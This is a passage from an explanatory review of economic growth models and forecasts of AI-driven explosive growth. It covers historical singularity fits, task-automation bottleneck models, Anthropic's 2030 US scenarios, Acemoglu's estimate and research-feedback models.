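He also tested how well the curve fits, and it misses two large events. When he used only data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths, so the industrial revolution far exceeded the earlier pattern. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the curve predicts. At 2019's level of output, his fitted equation implies growth of about 7% a year, more than twice the actual rate. With data only up to 2000, the median date for the singularity was 2031. Adding the next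 19 years of data moved it to 2047, and a forecast deserves little trust when its date recedes almost as fast as time passes.

### Growth in steps

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, interprets much the same history as long periods of steady growth separated by accelerations. He fitted three exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BC, most of them from the economic historian Brad DeLong. He joined the curves with a formula that allows each transition to be sharp or gradual.

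| Growth mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The model with steps had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple curve with a singularity, although it has more parameters to adjust. Each new growth mode grew over a hundred times faster than the one before. If another mode followed the same pattern, output would double about every one to two weeks. Hanson's estimates of when this might start range from 1976 to 2120, depending on which past period he used as a guide.

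A transition of this kind would come with much less warning than Roodman's curve, because the new mode starts small. In Hanson's illustration, a new mode raises the growth rate in 2041 by 6% over its previous level, after raising it by less than 0.4% the year before. Within six years of becoming noticeable, the new mode multiplies output by more than all growth from 2 million BC to 2040 did.

The best place to look for early signs would be activities that already grow at the new, faster pace. Hanson suggests that science was one of these before industry came to dominate the economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, a time when world output took around a century to double.

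Hanson's model has also overpredicted recent growth. If industry had become dominant in 2020, growth should have reached about 5.5% by then, on its way to a rate that doubles output every 6.3 years. Official figures have stayed near 3%. Part of the gap comes from the data, since DeLong (1998) "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied growth in output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for new kinds of goods. That adds about 0.7 percentage points a year on average, too little to close the gap.

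Roodman and Hanson therefore reach very different conclusions about how much warning there would be, from largely the same history. Both generalise from two great accelerations, the coming of farming and of industry, and neither model predicted the growth of the past few decades.

### Whether past accelerations passed Christiano's test

*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020) takes a simpler approach, checking each past acceleration without fitting a curve. It uses world output estimates from Wikipedia, most of which are DeLong's. For each time output doubled in *n* years, AI Impacts checked whether it had already doubled in 4*n* years or fewer before that doubling began.

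It found two probable exceptions:

- Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years.
- Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years. Records from before then are sparse, but at the growth rate they suggest, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

The recovery after 1300 was almost a case of output doubling in 300 years without first having doubled in 1,200. Output doubled between 1300 and 1600 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200.

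The industrial revolution easily passed the test that each doubling of output should take more than a quarter as long as the one before it. In Roodman's figures, output took about 130 years to double after 1700, then about 60 years and then about 33.

One well-documented revolution thus fits Christiano's pattern, and an older one, known only from rough estimates, probably doesn't. Two cases are too few to tell how often accelerations come without warning, but they do show that Christiano's pattern is not a general rule of economic growth.

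### How far to trust the ancient figures

Nobody measured world output in 4000 BC, so figures for that period are estimates. The margins of error Roodman used, which come from a database of past populations, are ±100% for 10,000 BC, ±75% for AD 1, ±25% for 1700 and ±5% for 1900.

Errors of this size can remove an apparent acceleration. In Roodman's table, output grew by about 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by about 0.08% a year from then until 1500. If output in AD 1 was 75% higher than his figure, growth was about 0.045% a year in both periods.

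Roodman's date for the singularity is much less sensitive to the early figures. When he raised or lowered them together by as much as a factor of 2.7, the median moved only to 2043 or 2050. But the choice between a smooth curve and a series of steps does depend on these figures. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had built a statistical model of this kind conceded that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may reveal no more than verbal debate.

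There is better evidence that growth accelerated a great deal at some point. In a review of Davidson's 2021 report, the economist Ben Jones repeats the argument that if incomes had grown nearly as fast before 1870 as afterwards, people in earlier centuries would have been too poor to feed themselves. Income per person must therefore have grown at close to 0% a year for most of history. Jones accepts that a large acceleration followed, but considers it an open question whether it was gradual or a single jump in the nineteenth century.

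### Why growth stopped accelerating

According to Roodman's table, world output doubled in about 15 years from 1950, then in about 18, then in about 21. With φ = 0.55, the doubling times would have been about 15, 10 and 7 years. Annual growth averaged 4.9% from 1950 to 1973 and 3.4% from 1973 to 2019.

Davidson attributes this to the demographic transition, the change from large families to small ones as societies grow richer, which he dates to about 1880. Before it, new ideas raised output, higher output allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas. Afterwards, higher output made people richer but no longer increased their number, so the feedback stopped. The transition came later in poorer countries, which fits the late peak in world growth. Women worldwide had 5.0 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.5 in the late 2010s. When Roodman fitted his model to population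 alone, the median date for the singularity moved to 2175.

This account doesn't easily explain why growth in the richest countries didn't fall along with population growth. Roodman notes that US population growth dropped from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at a nearly constant rate. Davidson answers that the number of researchers continued to rise quickly even though the population didn't. New ideas became harder to find, so a growing number of researchers produced only steady growth. The number of researchers will probably grow more slowly as population growth declines, and without help from AI, growth in income per person would then slow too.

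AI could restart the feedback because people could use higher output to build more AI systems, regardless of birth rates. If these systems replaced human labour well enough in both production and research, new ideas would again lead to more minds and so to more ideas. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also warns that limits set by human fertility might no longer apply if machines could replace human labour.

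If Davidson is right about the cause of the pause, there is much less reason to believe Roodman's date of 2047. The feedback behind his curve has already stopped, and when it restarts depends on when AI becomes good enough, which we can't predict from past output. The old value of φ may not apply either, because children take about twenty years to become workers, while a company can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has the computers to run it.

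For the near future, Davidson gives more weight to the past 150 years of steady growth, because the data are newer and better. For longer periods, he gives increasing weight to the long-run acceleration. He concludes that growth above 30% by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too. The experts in a survey he cites were much more confident. On average they expected income per person to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them thought it 90% likely that the average would be below 5%. The survey had shown them growth rates for the twentieth century but not for earlier millennia, and had not mentioned AI.

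Jones considers 30% growth very unlikely. He objects to Davidson's argument that because growth has risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it could rise tenfold again. The ratio depends entirely on the starting point. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was once zero, the ratio is infinite. He thinks history reliably shows only an increase of about three percentage points. He adds that 30% growth would make people about a thousand times richer in 25 years, while incomes in the United States today are only about a hundred times the level needed to avoid starvation.

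In his reply, Davidson imagines two economists in 1600. One argues that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3% and could rise tenfold again. The other, who turns out to be wrong, argues that growth has risen by only about 0.3 percentage points and that 3% growth would be absurd. Davidson also proposes counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of output, so that a starting rate near zero can't produce an enormous ratio. But he agrees that the ratio depends on uncertain ancient figures and says he now relies on it less.

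The example of 1600 is a good reason not to dismiss 30% growth just because it has never happened, but it gives no reason to expect such growth, since a rule that worked once may not work again. Jones's doubts rest mainly on obstacles to growth rather than on history. He expects owners and workers in threatened industries to resist rapid change, and he thinks the tasks that AI cannot speed up will limit the whole economy. He points out that computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year for decades, while US productivity growth has, if anything, slowed.

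## Economic models of automation and what delays growth

Growth models make Ben Jones's objection about bottlenecks precise enough to calculate with. They also show why very fast growth is possible in principle.

### When machines can do the work of people

Today, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If a third of income goes to the owners of capital, doubling the number of machines and buildings raises output by only about 26%. Doubling them again raises output by another 26%, but takes twice as many new ones. Investment therefore can't sustain growth on its own, so rich countries depend on better technology to keep growing.

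If machines could do everything that workers do, doubling the machines would double output. In their literature review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek show that growth would then depend on how quickly machines can make more machines. Suppose that each year machines produce goods worth half their own price, their owners reinvest 30% of this output, and 5% of the machines wear out. The stock of machines and output would both grow by 10% a year, without any new inventions. If better technology doubled what each machine produces, growth would rise to 25%. The technological progress that gives steady growth today would therefore make such an economy grow faster and faster. Moll and Imas, who doubt that double-digit growth is near, get a similar result from an undergraduate textbook model.

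Scarce natural resources could slow growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who points out that even a century of 3.5% growth would multiply output about thirtyfold, which the resources we now use could not support. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources receive less than 5% of income, that this share is not noticeably rising, and that people use less than a five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the earth's surface.

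They also calculate how a fixed supply of land would affect growth. If landowners receive 5% of income and machines do all the work, long-run growth is productivity growth divided by 0.05. In today's economy, the divisor is labour's share of income, about 0.67. With productivity growing at 1.2% a year and a constant population, growth would rise from 1.8% to 24%. But reaching that rate could take a very long time. With a constant saving rate and 5% of machines wearing out each year, an economy that grew at 6% when machines took over would need about 40 years to reach 10%. Growth would jump immediately only if the machines were already cheap and productive when they took over.

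Full automation doesn't require a breakthrough in AI. If machines that do all work can be built at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. In Trammell and Korinek's model, growth is steady until wages reach that point and superexponential afterwards, so the change couldn't be predicted from earlier growth figures.

### When machines can do research

Automating research but not production has much less certain effects. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that each 1% of growth in research effort sustains only about a third of a percent of productivity growth, because ideas become harder to find. Call this ratio *r*, and let the population grow by *n* percent a year:

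1. If people do the research, effort grows with the population, so productivity grows at *rn*.
2. If machines do it, effort grows with total output, which rises with both population and productivity. Productivity growth *g* must then satisfy *g* = *r*(*n* + *g*), which gives *g* = *rn*/(1 − *r*).

With *r* = 1/3 and a population growing by 1% a year, fully automating research would raise productivity growth from 0.33% to 0.5%, an increase that would barely show up in the long-run figures.

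The result changes if *r* is above 1, because each improvement then makes possible more than enough research to produce the next one. Trammell and Korinek give reasons why *r* might be higher for AI. Developers can copy their best artificial researcher, and one large system may coordinate its work better than many separate brains can. The ratio also seems to be about 5 for computer chips and above 1 for software. But research may need information that only real economic activity generates, in which case even a huge number of artificial researchers would have to wait for it.

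A temporary surge is possible even with a low *r*. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the human brain. That is about the number of human researchers in the world, and the capacity has been doubling every ten months. The surge could become permanent if it led to machines that could do all other work too.

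If machines do both production and research, the two feedbacks add together. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu show in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that growth becomes explosive if *r* plus the exponent on capital is above 1. The exponent is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%, about 0.33 today. With their *r* of 0.32, growth becomes explosive once the exponent exceeds 0.68. If machines do everything and landowners receive 5% of income, the exponent is 0.95, so land no longer prevents a singularity as it did when only production was automated.

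### How bottlenecks limit the gain

These results assume that machines can do all the work. To study the transition to full automation, economists use a model in which output requires many different tasks and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Charles Jones developed an influential version.

With σ = 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task that get done, which is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals.

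1. At first, workers do one unit of every task. The average is 1, so output is 1.
2. AI makes half of the tasks costless, so the economy can have as much of them as it likes. Those tasks now contribute 0 to the average, which falls to 0.5. Output rises to 2.
3. The workers who did those tasks move to the other half. Each remaining task now has twice as many workers, so two units get done. The average falls to 0.25, and output rises to 4.

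In general, making a share β of tasks free multiplies output by at most (1 − β)^(1/(σ − 1)). With σ = 0.5, the maximum is 1.56 times for a fifth of tasks and 4 times for half. Spread over ten years, these gains would add up to about 4.6% and 15% a year to growth, respectively. Even if the automated tasks weren't free and AI supplied only ten units of each, automating half of all tasks would still multiply output by 3.3.

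| σ | 20% of tasks costless | Growth added over ten years | 50% of tasks costless | Growth added over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.25 times | 2.3% a year | 2 times | 7.2% a year |
| 0.3 | 1.4 times | 3.2% | 2.7 times | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.56 times | 4.6% | 4 times | 15% |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 7.7% | 10 times | 26% |
| 0.9 | 9.3 times | 25% | 1,024 times | 100% |

As σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, approaches 0, the only gain from making some tasks costless comes from moving workers to the remaining tasks. The gain from making any task costless grows without limit as σ approaches 1.

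Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is therefore about σ. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the US economy, based on how firms substitute capital for labour. They calculate that automating 90% of tasks at σ = 0.5 would multiply output a hundredfold, and think that σ would have to be below about a third to prevent enormous gains. Even at 0.3, the formula gives a 27-fold increase. Whether that would count as explosive growth depends mainly on how long the automation took. The increase would add 39% a year if it were spread over ten years, but less than 9% a year over forty.

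In this model, growth could also have stayed fairly steady through two centuries of automation. If firms automate a constant fraction *x* of the remaining human tasks each year and machines are plentiful, output grows at about *x*/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.3, automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year gives growth of 2.4%. For 10% growth, firms would have to automate 7% a year, about four times as much. Aghion, Jones and Jones found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated both production and research, but that hard-to-improve sectors could keep it bounded.

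### What past automation suggests about weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti later tried to measure this process in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), which uses the term "weak links" for the tasks that hold back output. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in several parts of the US economy and estimate the share done by machines in each decade. In private business as a whole, the estimated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

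They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Automating a task brings no gain at first, because a firm switches to a machine when it costs the same as the worker. The gain comes as the machine keeps improving. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

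These figures depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation was actually half as fast as those answers imply, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti have firmer evidence that weak links exist. Owners of computers received about 4.3% of business income around 2000, and that share has since fallen to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously. An input's share of income falls like this when the input becomes plentiful and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1. They use a σ of 0.3, lower than most estimates for capital and labour, because those estimates also include firms' freedom to automate more tasks.

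With σ at 0.3, they calculate that infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth if the displaced workers added nothing elsewhere. If all of them could move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, the gain would be nearly 80%. Retraining a lawyer as an electrician takes time, so the true figure is probably between the two, and closer to the lower one at first.

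Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run it at two speeds:

- If machines improve as fast as they have in private business as a whole, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth.
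- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is 4.2% in 2020, 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040. Income becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

On the faster path, growth reaches 10% a year almost twenty years before the singularity, which is clearly early acceleration. The simulation starts with growth at about 4% a year, twice the usual US rate, so its dates are not a forecast.

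In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the model leaves out much of what is new about AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. The model also has no digital workers whose number could grow with investment. Its parameters come from decades in which AI could do very little, so they may no longer apply.

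Research aimed at bottlenecks seems the most important of these omissions. If companies could find and remove weak links as quickly as they appeared, σ would matter much less. But some weak links are hard to remove by spending more on research. Jones and Tonetti mention rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts that people may keep jobs like dementia care, but argues that industry can expand without them. It predicts that most bottlenecks after 2030 will involve things like energy instead of human labour.

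### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they say must all hold for growth to reach double digits in the next 10 to 15 years. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but doubt that the economy can keep up.

#### Fast automation across the whole economy

Past technologies spread slowly. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as American industry's main source of power until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* Laws could delay AI further, but Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they would have to last for decades and cover most of the world, even as the technology got cheaper and any country that abandoned them could gain an economy many times larger. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating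 and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers took both abroad anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

This is a good argument that regulation won't prevent fast growth forever, but a weak one that it won't delay it, since the English bans lasted about sixty years. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that long delays are possible. A stronger reply is that fast growth doesn't require automating the whole economy. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* describes a simulation in which growth can exceed 20% once AI does 30% of tasks. Besiroglu points out in *The Great Inflection?*, an Asterisk debate about explosive growth, that countries catching up with richer ones have repeatedly grown by more than 10% a year. Those countries were copying existing technology, but their growth shows that factories and cities can expand at that pace.

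#### Continued spending on what AI makes cheap

When a product gets cheaper, people often spend less of their income on it. Suppose half of all spending goes to goods whose output AI raises by 30% a year, and the rest to services that grow by 2%. Total growth is 16%. If falling prices shrink the first group to a tenth of spending, growth drops to 4.8%, even though AI is advancing just as fast. According to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Imas expects spending to move to goods and services that customers value partly because humans produce them.

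Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that people who make this argument underestimate how well AI could replace human workers. Trammell and Korinek think people may stay in demand for childcare, sport and religious services, and say economic theory cannot predict the price of such services. They also describe how output could grow quickly even if consumers insist on human workers. Machines could build more machines without people, and new machines count towards GDP. This works only while investors expect to find a use for those machines, so it could support a long boom more easily than permanent growth.

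#### Enough buyers and enough investment

If workers lose their wages, somebody else has to buy what the machines produce or invest the proceeds. In a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, automation leads to growth of either 11.7% or 2.2% a year, depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026).

Trammell and Korinek note that people who live off capital currently save more of their income than people who live off wages, so shifting income to capital owners could raise investment. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if an AI that replaces one worker costs $15,000 in computing, an economy that saves about 20% of its income can grow by 30% a year with no technological progress. Many Western countries have saved that much. Delays of a few years in turning savings into working AI would lower growth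 only slightly.

But the calculation is very sensitive to the price of AI. At $150,000 per worker, a price based on a high estimate of the brain's computing power, the economy would have to save everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu expect falling hardware prices to help, but they leave out the cost of robots.

#### No destructive cyber incidents

Theories that predict explosive growth also assume that AI-driven cyberattacks won't destroy much economic value, which Moll and Imas think could be wrong. Charles Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links could make such attacks more damaging, because breaking one essential link, such as the financial system, can stop everything that depends on it.

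Attacks would probably have to do enormous damage to explain slow growth by themselves. A permanent loss of 5% of output lowers average growth over ten years by only about half a percentage point. To bring average growth down from 10% to 5% over a decade, attacks would have to leave output 37% lower at the end than it would otherwise have been. Fear of attacks might do more harm than the attacks themselves if it made banks and hospitals slow to adopt AI.

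#### Explosive technological progress

Double-digit growth would be easier to reach if AI automated research and technology then improved explosively, but this may not be necessary. In Trammell and Korinek's models, machines that can do all work except research raise growth dramatically even if technology doesn't improve. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work. It cites an official US estimate that privately funded research contributes only about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

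So Moll and Imas go too far in saying that all five assumptions must hold. But if this one doesn't hold, the others matter more, because without better technology, growth depends on quickly automating a great deal of ordinary work and building enough machines to do it.

The task model gives a rough estimate of how much automation each forecast requires. In an economy that would otherwise grow by 2% a year, AI would have to make 12% of tasks costless within ten years if σ is 0.5, or 16% if σ is 0.3, for growth to average about 4.5%, the middle of Moll and Imas's baseline. That baseline already implies rapid automation by historical standards, and 10% growth would require almost three times as much, or 32% and 42% of tasks respectively.

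Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so both pairs could be right.

### When the extra growth arrives

Suppose AI makes another 5% of today's tasks costless every year, so that the last human tasks are automated in year 20. The table shows how much this adds to growth in selected years, depending on σ and on whether displaced workers can do the remaining tasks.

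| | Year 1 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 18 | Year 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5, workers can move | 11% | 21% | 44% | 125% | 300% |
| σ = 0.3, workers can move | 8% | 15% | 30% | 78% | 169% |
| σ = 0.3, workers cannot move | 2% | 4% | 8% | 19% | 35% |
| σ = 0.1, workers cannot move | 0.6% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 8% |

In year 20, output becomes infinite in the model. In reality, it would be limited by the number of machines.

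If workers can move, growth is unusually high from the start, and the economy easily passes Christiano's four-year test. If they cannot and σ is 0.3, automation alone almost exactly doubles total output in the four years before year 20, so the economy is on the borderline of passing. If σ is instead 0.1, the economy clearly fails the test, and for most of the twenty years statisticians could attribute everything they saw to an ordinary boom.

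Bottlenecks therefore don't delay growth much if workers can move to where the bottlenecks are. Even with σ near 0, workers who can move freely would add 5% to growth in year 1 and 10% in year 10. Gains come late when bottlenecks are severe and the people AI displaces can't help relieve them.

The pace of automation matters just as much. If some tasks are much harder than others, or companies need years to build enough machines, the gains are spread over time and growth may never be spectacular. Charles Jones expects faster growth only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, and Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites his article as a reason to expect small effects in the medium term. If AI instead became able to do many of the hardest tasks at about the same time, growth could stay ordinary for years and then rise suddenly.

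Some bottlenecks may be permanent. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* describes models in which partial automation causes double-digit growth for decades before the tasks still done by humans slow it down. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model by Davidson and colleagues in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

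Growth data might not show which long-run outcome is coming. Jones and Tonetti ran their slower simulation with three different endings, and the growth paths were indistinguishable for the first 75 years. In one, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In another, people always do 3% of tasks, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. In the third, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

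## Simulated growth paths to 2030 and beyond

Jones and Tonetti project the automation of the past seventy years forward. Other researchers start from what AI can do now and how quickly companies are adopting it, and simulate output growth for each of the next few years.

### Three scenarios for the United States

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published a model of the US economy up to 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare three scenarios, without estimating how likely each one is. In the model, AI affects only cognitive work, which employs 62% of American workers and includes management, sales and office jobs. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the tasks that AI can't perform limit output.

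How much AI raises productivity depends on the share of the economy's tasks it can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much it helps each time.

| In January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often those tasks are done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time | 35% | 57% | 123% |
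| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the substantial scenario, for example, AI does 40% of the work in 30% of tasks, or 12% of all work that people did before. A productivity gain of 57% is 0.45 in logarithms, and labour receives 60% of income, so TFP rises by about 0.12 × 0.45 × 0.6, or 3%. GDP rises by more because firms also buy more machines and computers.

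All three scenarios start from the estimate that, in mid-2026, AI affected 14% of tasks and did 10% of the work in those tasks. The 14% comes from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the 10% is a judgement. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, but most of them used it for only a few tasks.

The published inputs and equations also give approximate growth rates for the years before 2030. For simplicity, the next table assumes that workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones immediately, and leaves out AI's small effect on the discovery of new ideas.

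| Growth during | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 4% |
| 2027 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 7% |
| 2028 | 2.3% | 4.3% | 13% |
| 2029 | 2.4% | 5.6% | 19% |

In the full model, many displaced office workers struggle to find work in other occupations. This hardly affects the modest and substantial paths, but it lowers 2029 growth on the extreme path from 19% to the published 15.4%. Unemployment on that path reaches 12%.

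Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. At the end of 2026, output on the simplified extreme path is less than 2% higher than on the modest path, and a year later it is about 7% higher. By January 2030 the difference is 30%, even if workers change jobs slowly. Growth rates diverge earlier than output does, and 7% growth in 2027 would already be far outside the normal American range.

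### Why these scenarios cannot lead to a singularity

AI barely speeds up research in this model. In any given year, the economy spends the same share of GDP on research with or without AI, so if AI makes GDP 5% higher, research spending is also 5% higher. That raises annual TFP growth from 1% to at most 1.05%. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues say the model omits important feedback between research and automation and therefore cannot produce a singularity.

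Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, reports that more than one outside economist thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. It also says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The model's inputs therefore include some of the effects of self-improvement, as rapid gains in what AI can do, but faster economic growth in the model does not speed up those gains.

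The scenarios stop at 2030 largely because the model has no advanced robots. If the simplified extreme path continued along the same curves, growth would peak at about 22% in 2030 and fall to about 16% in 2032, because AI would already be doing most cognitive work and there would be less left to automate. Even in this scenario, the boom would fade without robots or a much stronger effect on research.

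### How much capital the extreme scenario needs

TFP in the extreme scenario is only 13% higher than without AI. Most of the remaining increase in GDP comes from a capital stock that is 56% larger. At the model's ratio of capital to output, this means roughly $66 trillion of additional computers, machines and buildings by January 2030, nearly all of them built after mid-2026. To pay for them, Americans would have to invest about half of everything they produced in those three and a half years, on top of their ordinary investment, or borrow heavily from abroad.

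Korinek and colleagues accept that they assume more new capital than five years of saving at past rates would provide. They argue that automating office work mainly takes computers, which investors worldwide can finance and companies can install in a year or two. If investment responds a third as strongly, GDP in 2030 is 21% higher than it would be without AI, rather than 32% higher, but even that would take about $39 trillion. The 15.4% growth rate therefore looks too high for the assumed amount of automation, unless much less capital turns out to be enough.

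The substantial scenario is easier to finance and close to what the American public expects. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults how capable AI would be in 2030, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save, then ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was 5.3% growth in 2030, and the middle half of results ranged from about 3% to 10%.

### The lowest estimates

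The modest scenario is close to the work of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI takes over by the average cost saving on them:

1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and within ten years it would be worth using for 23% of those. That makes 4.6% of all tasks.
2. AI saves 27% of labour costs on these tasks. Labour makes up a little over half of their total cost, so the total saving is 14.4%.
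3. TFP therefore rises by 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66%, over ten years. This is less than 0.07% a year.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). Their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, with a median of 0.68. The formula gives this median if, for example, AI could affect 60% of tasks, it is worth using for half of them, it saves 40% of labour costs, and labour makes up 57% of total costs. Multiplying these four numbers gives 6.8% over ten years, ten times Acemoglu's result.

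Most of this gap comes from the share of tasks AI takes over, which is 30% in the example and 4.6% in Acemoglu's calculation. The 23% in the first step comes from a computer vision study that estimated what share of visual tasks were cheap enough to automate. Aghion and Bunel argue that more tasks will become worth automating as computing gets cheaper. This is a strong objection, because computing prices have fallen steeply for decades and could fall much further in ten years.

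Extra TFP also encourages firms to invest in more machines. With that investment included, AI raises annual GDP growth by about 0.1 percentage points under Acemoglu's estimate and by a little over 1 point under Aghion and Bunel's median estimate. An economy that grows at 2% without AI would grow at 2.1% under the first estimate and 3.1% under the second.

Neither estimate tests whether growth could accelerate sharply, because in the formula AI makes some tasks cheaper but the savings do not lead to better AI. Even if AI did every task and reduced labour costs to zero, the formula would give less than 6 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year over ten years. It is also reliable only if AI's effects are small.

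### When feedback becomes explosive

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, concentrate on this feedback. Korinek is one of the four authors. Their model has several kinds of research, including research on AI software, on computer chips and on technology in general, and progress in each can help the others. There are two feedback loops:

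- In the technological loop, better software and chips provide more and better artificial researchers, who improve software and chips again.
- In the economic loop, AI raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more computers and research, which raises output further.

Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research.

A simple sum shows why the result is so sensitive. Suppose that an extra dollar of output eventually leads to another 50 cents, which leads to another 25 cents, and so on, for a total of $2. If each dollar instead leads to another 90 cents, the total is $10. If each dollar leads to another dollar or more, the total has no limit.

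*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for non-specialists by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, estimates where this limit lies. Automating 8% of tasks in every part of the economy would double the long-run growth rate, and automating 13% would be enough for explosive growth. Chip research matters most, because diminishing returns to past research have been much weaker in that field. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary production.

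Passing the 13% threshold does not mean that growth will rise soon. If the feedback is only just strong enough, output may take many decades to approach infinity. But in one simulation where AI fully automates software research and 5% of tasks in the rest of the economy, the singularity arrives within six years.

### Output growth in the six years before the singularity

The assumptions behind this simulation allow a rough estimate of how fast output would grow on the way:

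1. AI does 5% of ordinary tasks, and labour receives about 60% of income. Without bottlenecks, 1% more AI labour then raises output by 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.03%.
2. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every seven months, and that better software cuts the computing needed for a given performance by about two-thirds a year. Together, these trends multiply AI labour by about ten every year.
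3. Ten times as much AI labour multiplies output by 10^0.03, or 1.07. AI would therefore add about 7 percentage points to annual growth at the start of the six years.
4. If the growth rate of AI labour then rises in inverse proportion to the time left, as in the simplest formula for a singularity, its contribution to output growth doubles by three years before the end and is six times as large one year before.

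Computing power may not keep growing this fast, so the second row of the table starts with AI labour growing only threefold a year, as it would if software kept improving but the number of chips stayed the same. Both rows include 3% growth from the rest of the economy.

| Years before the singularity | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour first grows tenfold a year | 10% | 11% | 13% | 17% | 24% | 44% |
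| AI labour first grows threefold a year | 6% | 7% | 8% | 10% | 13% | 23% |

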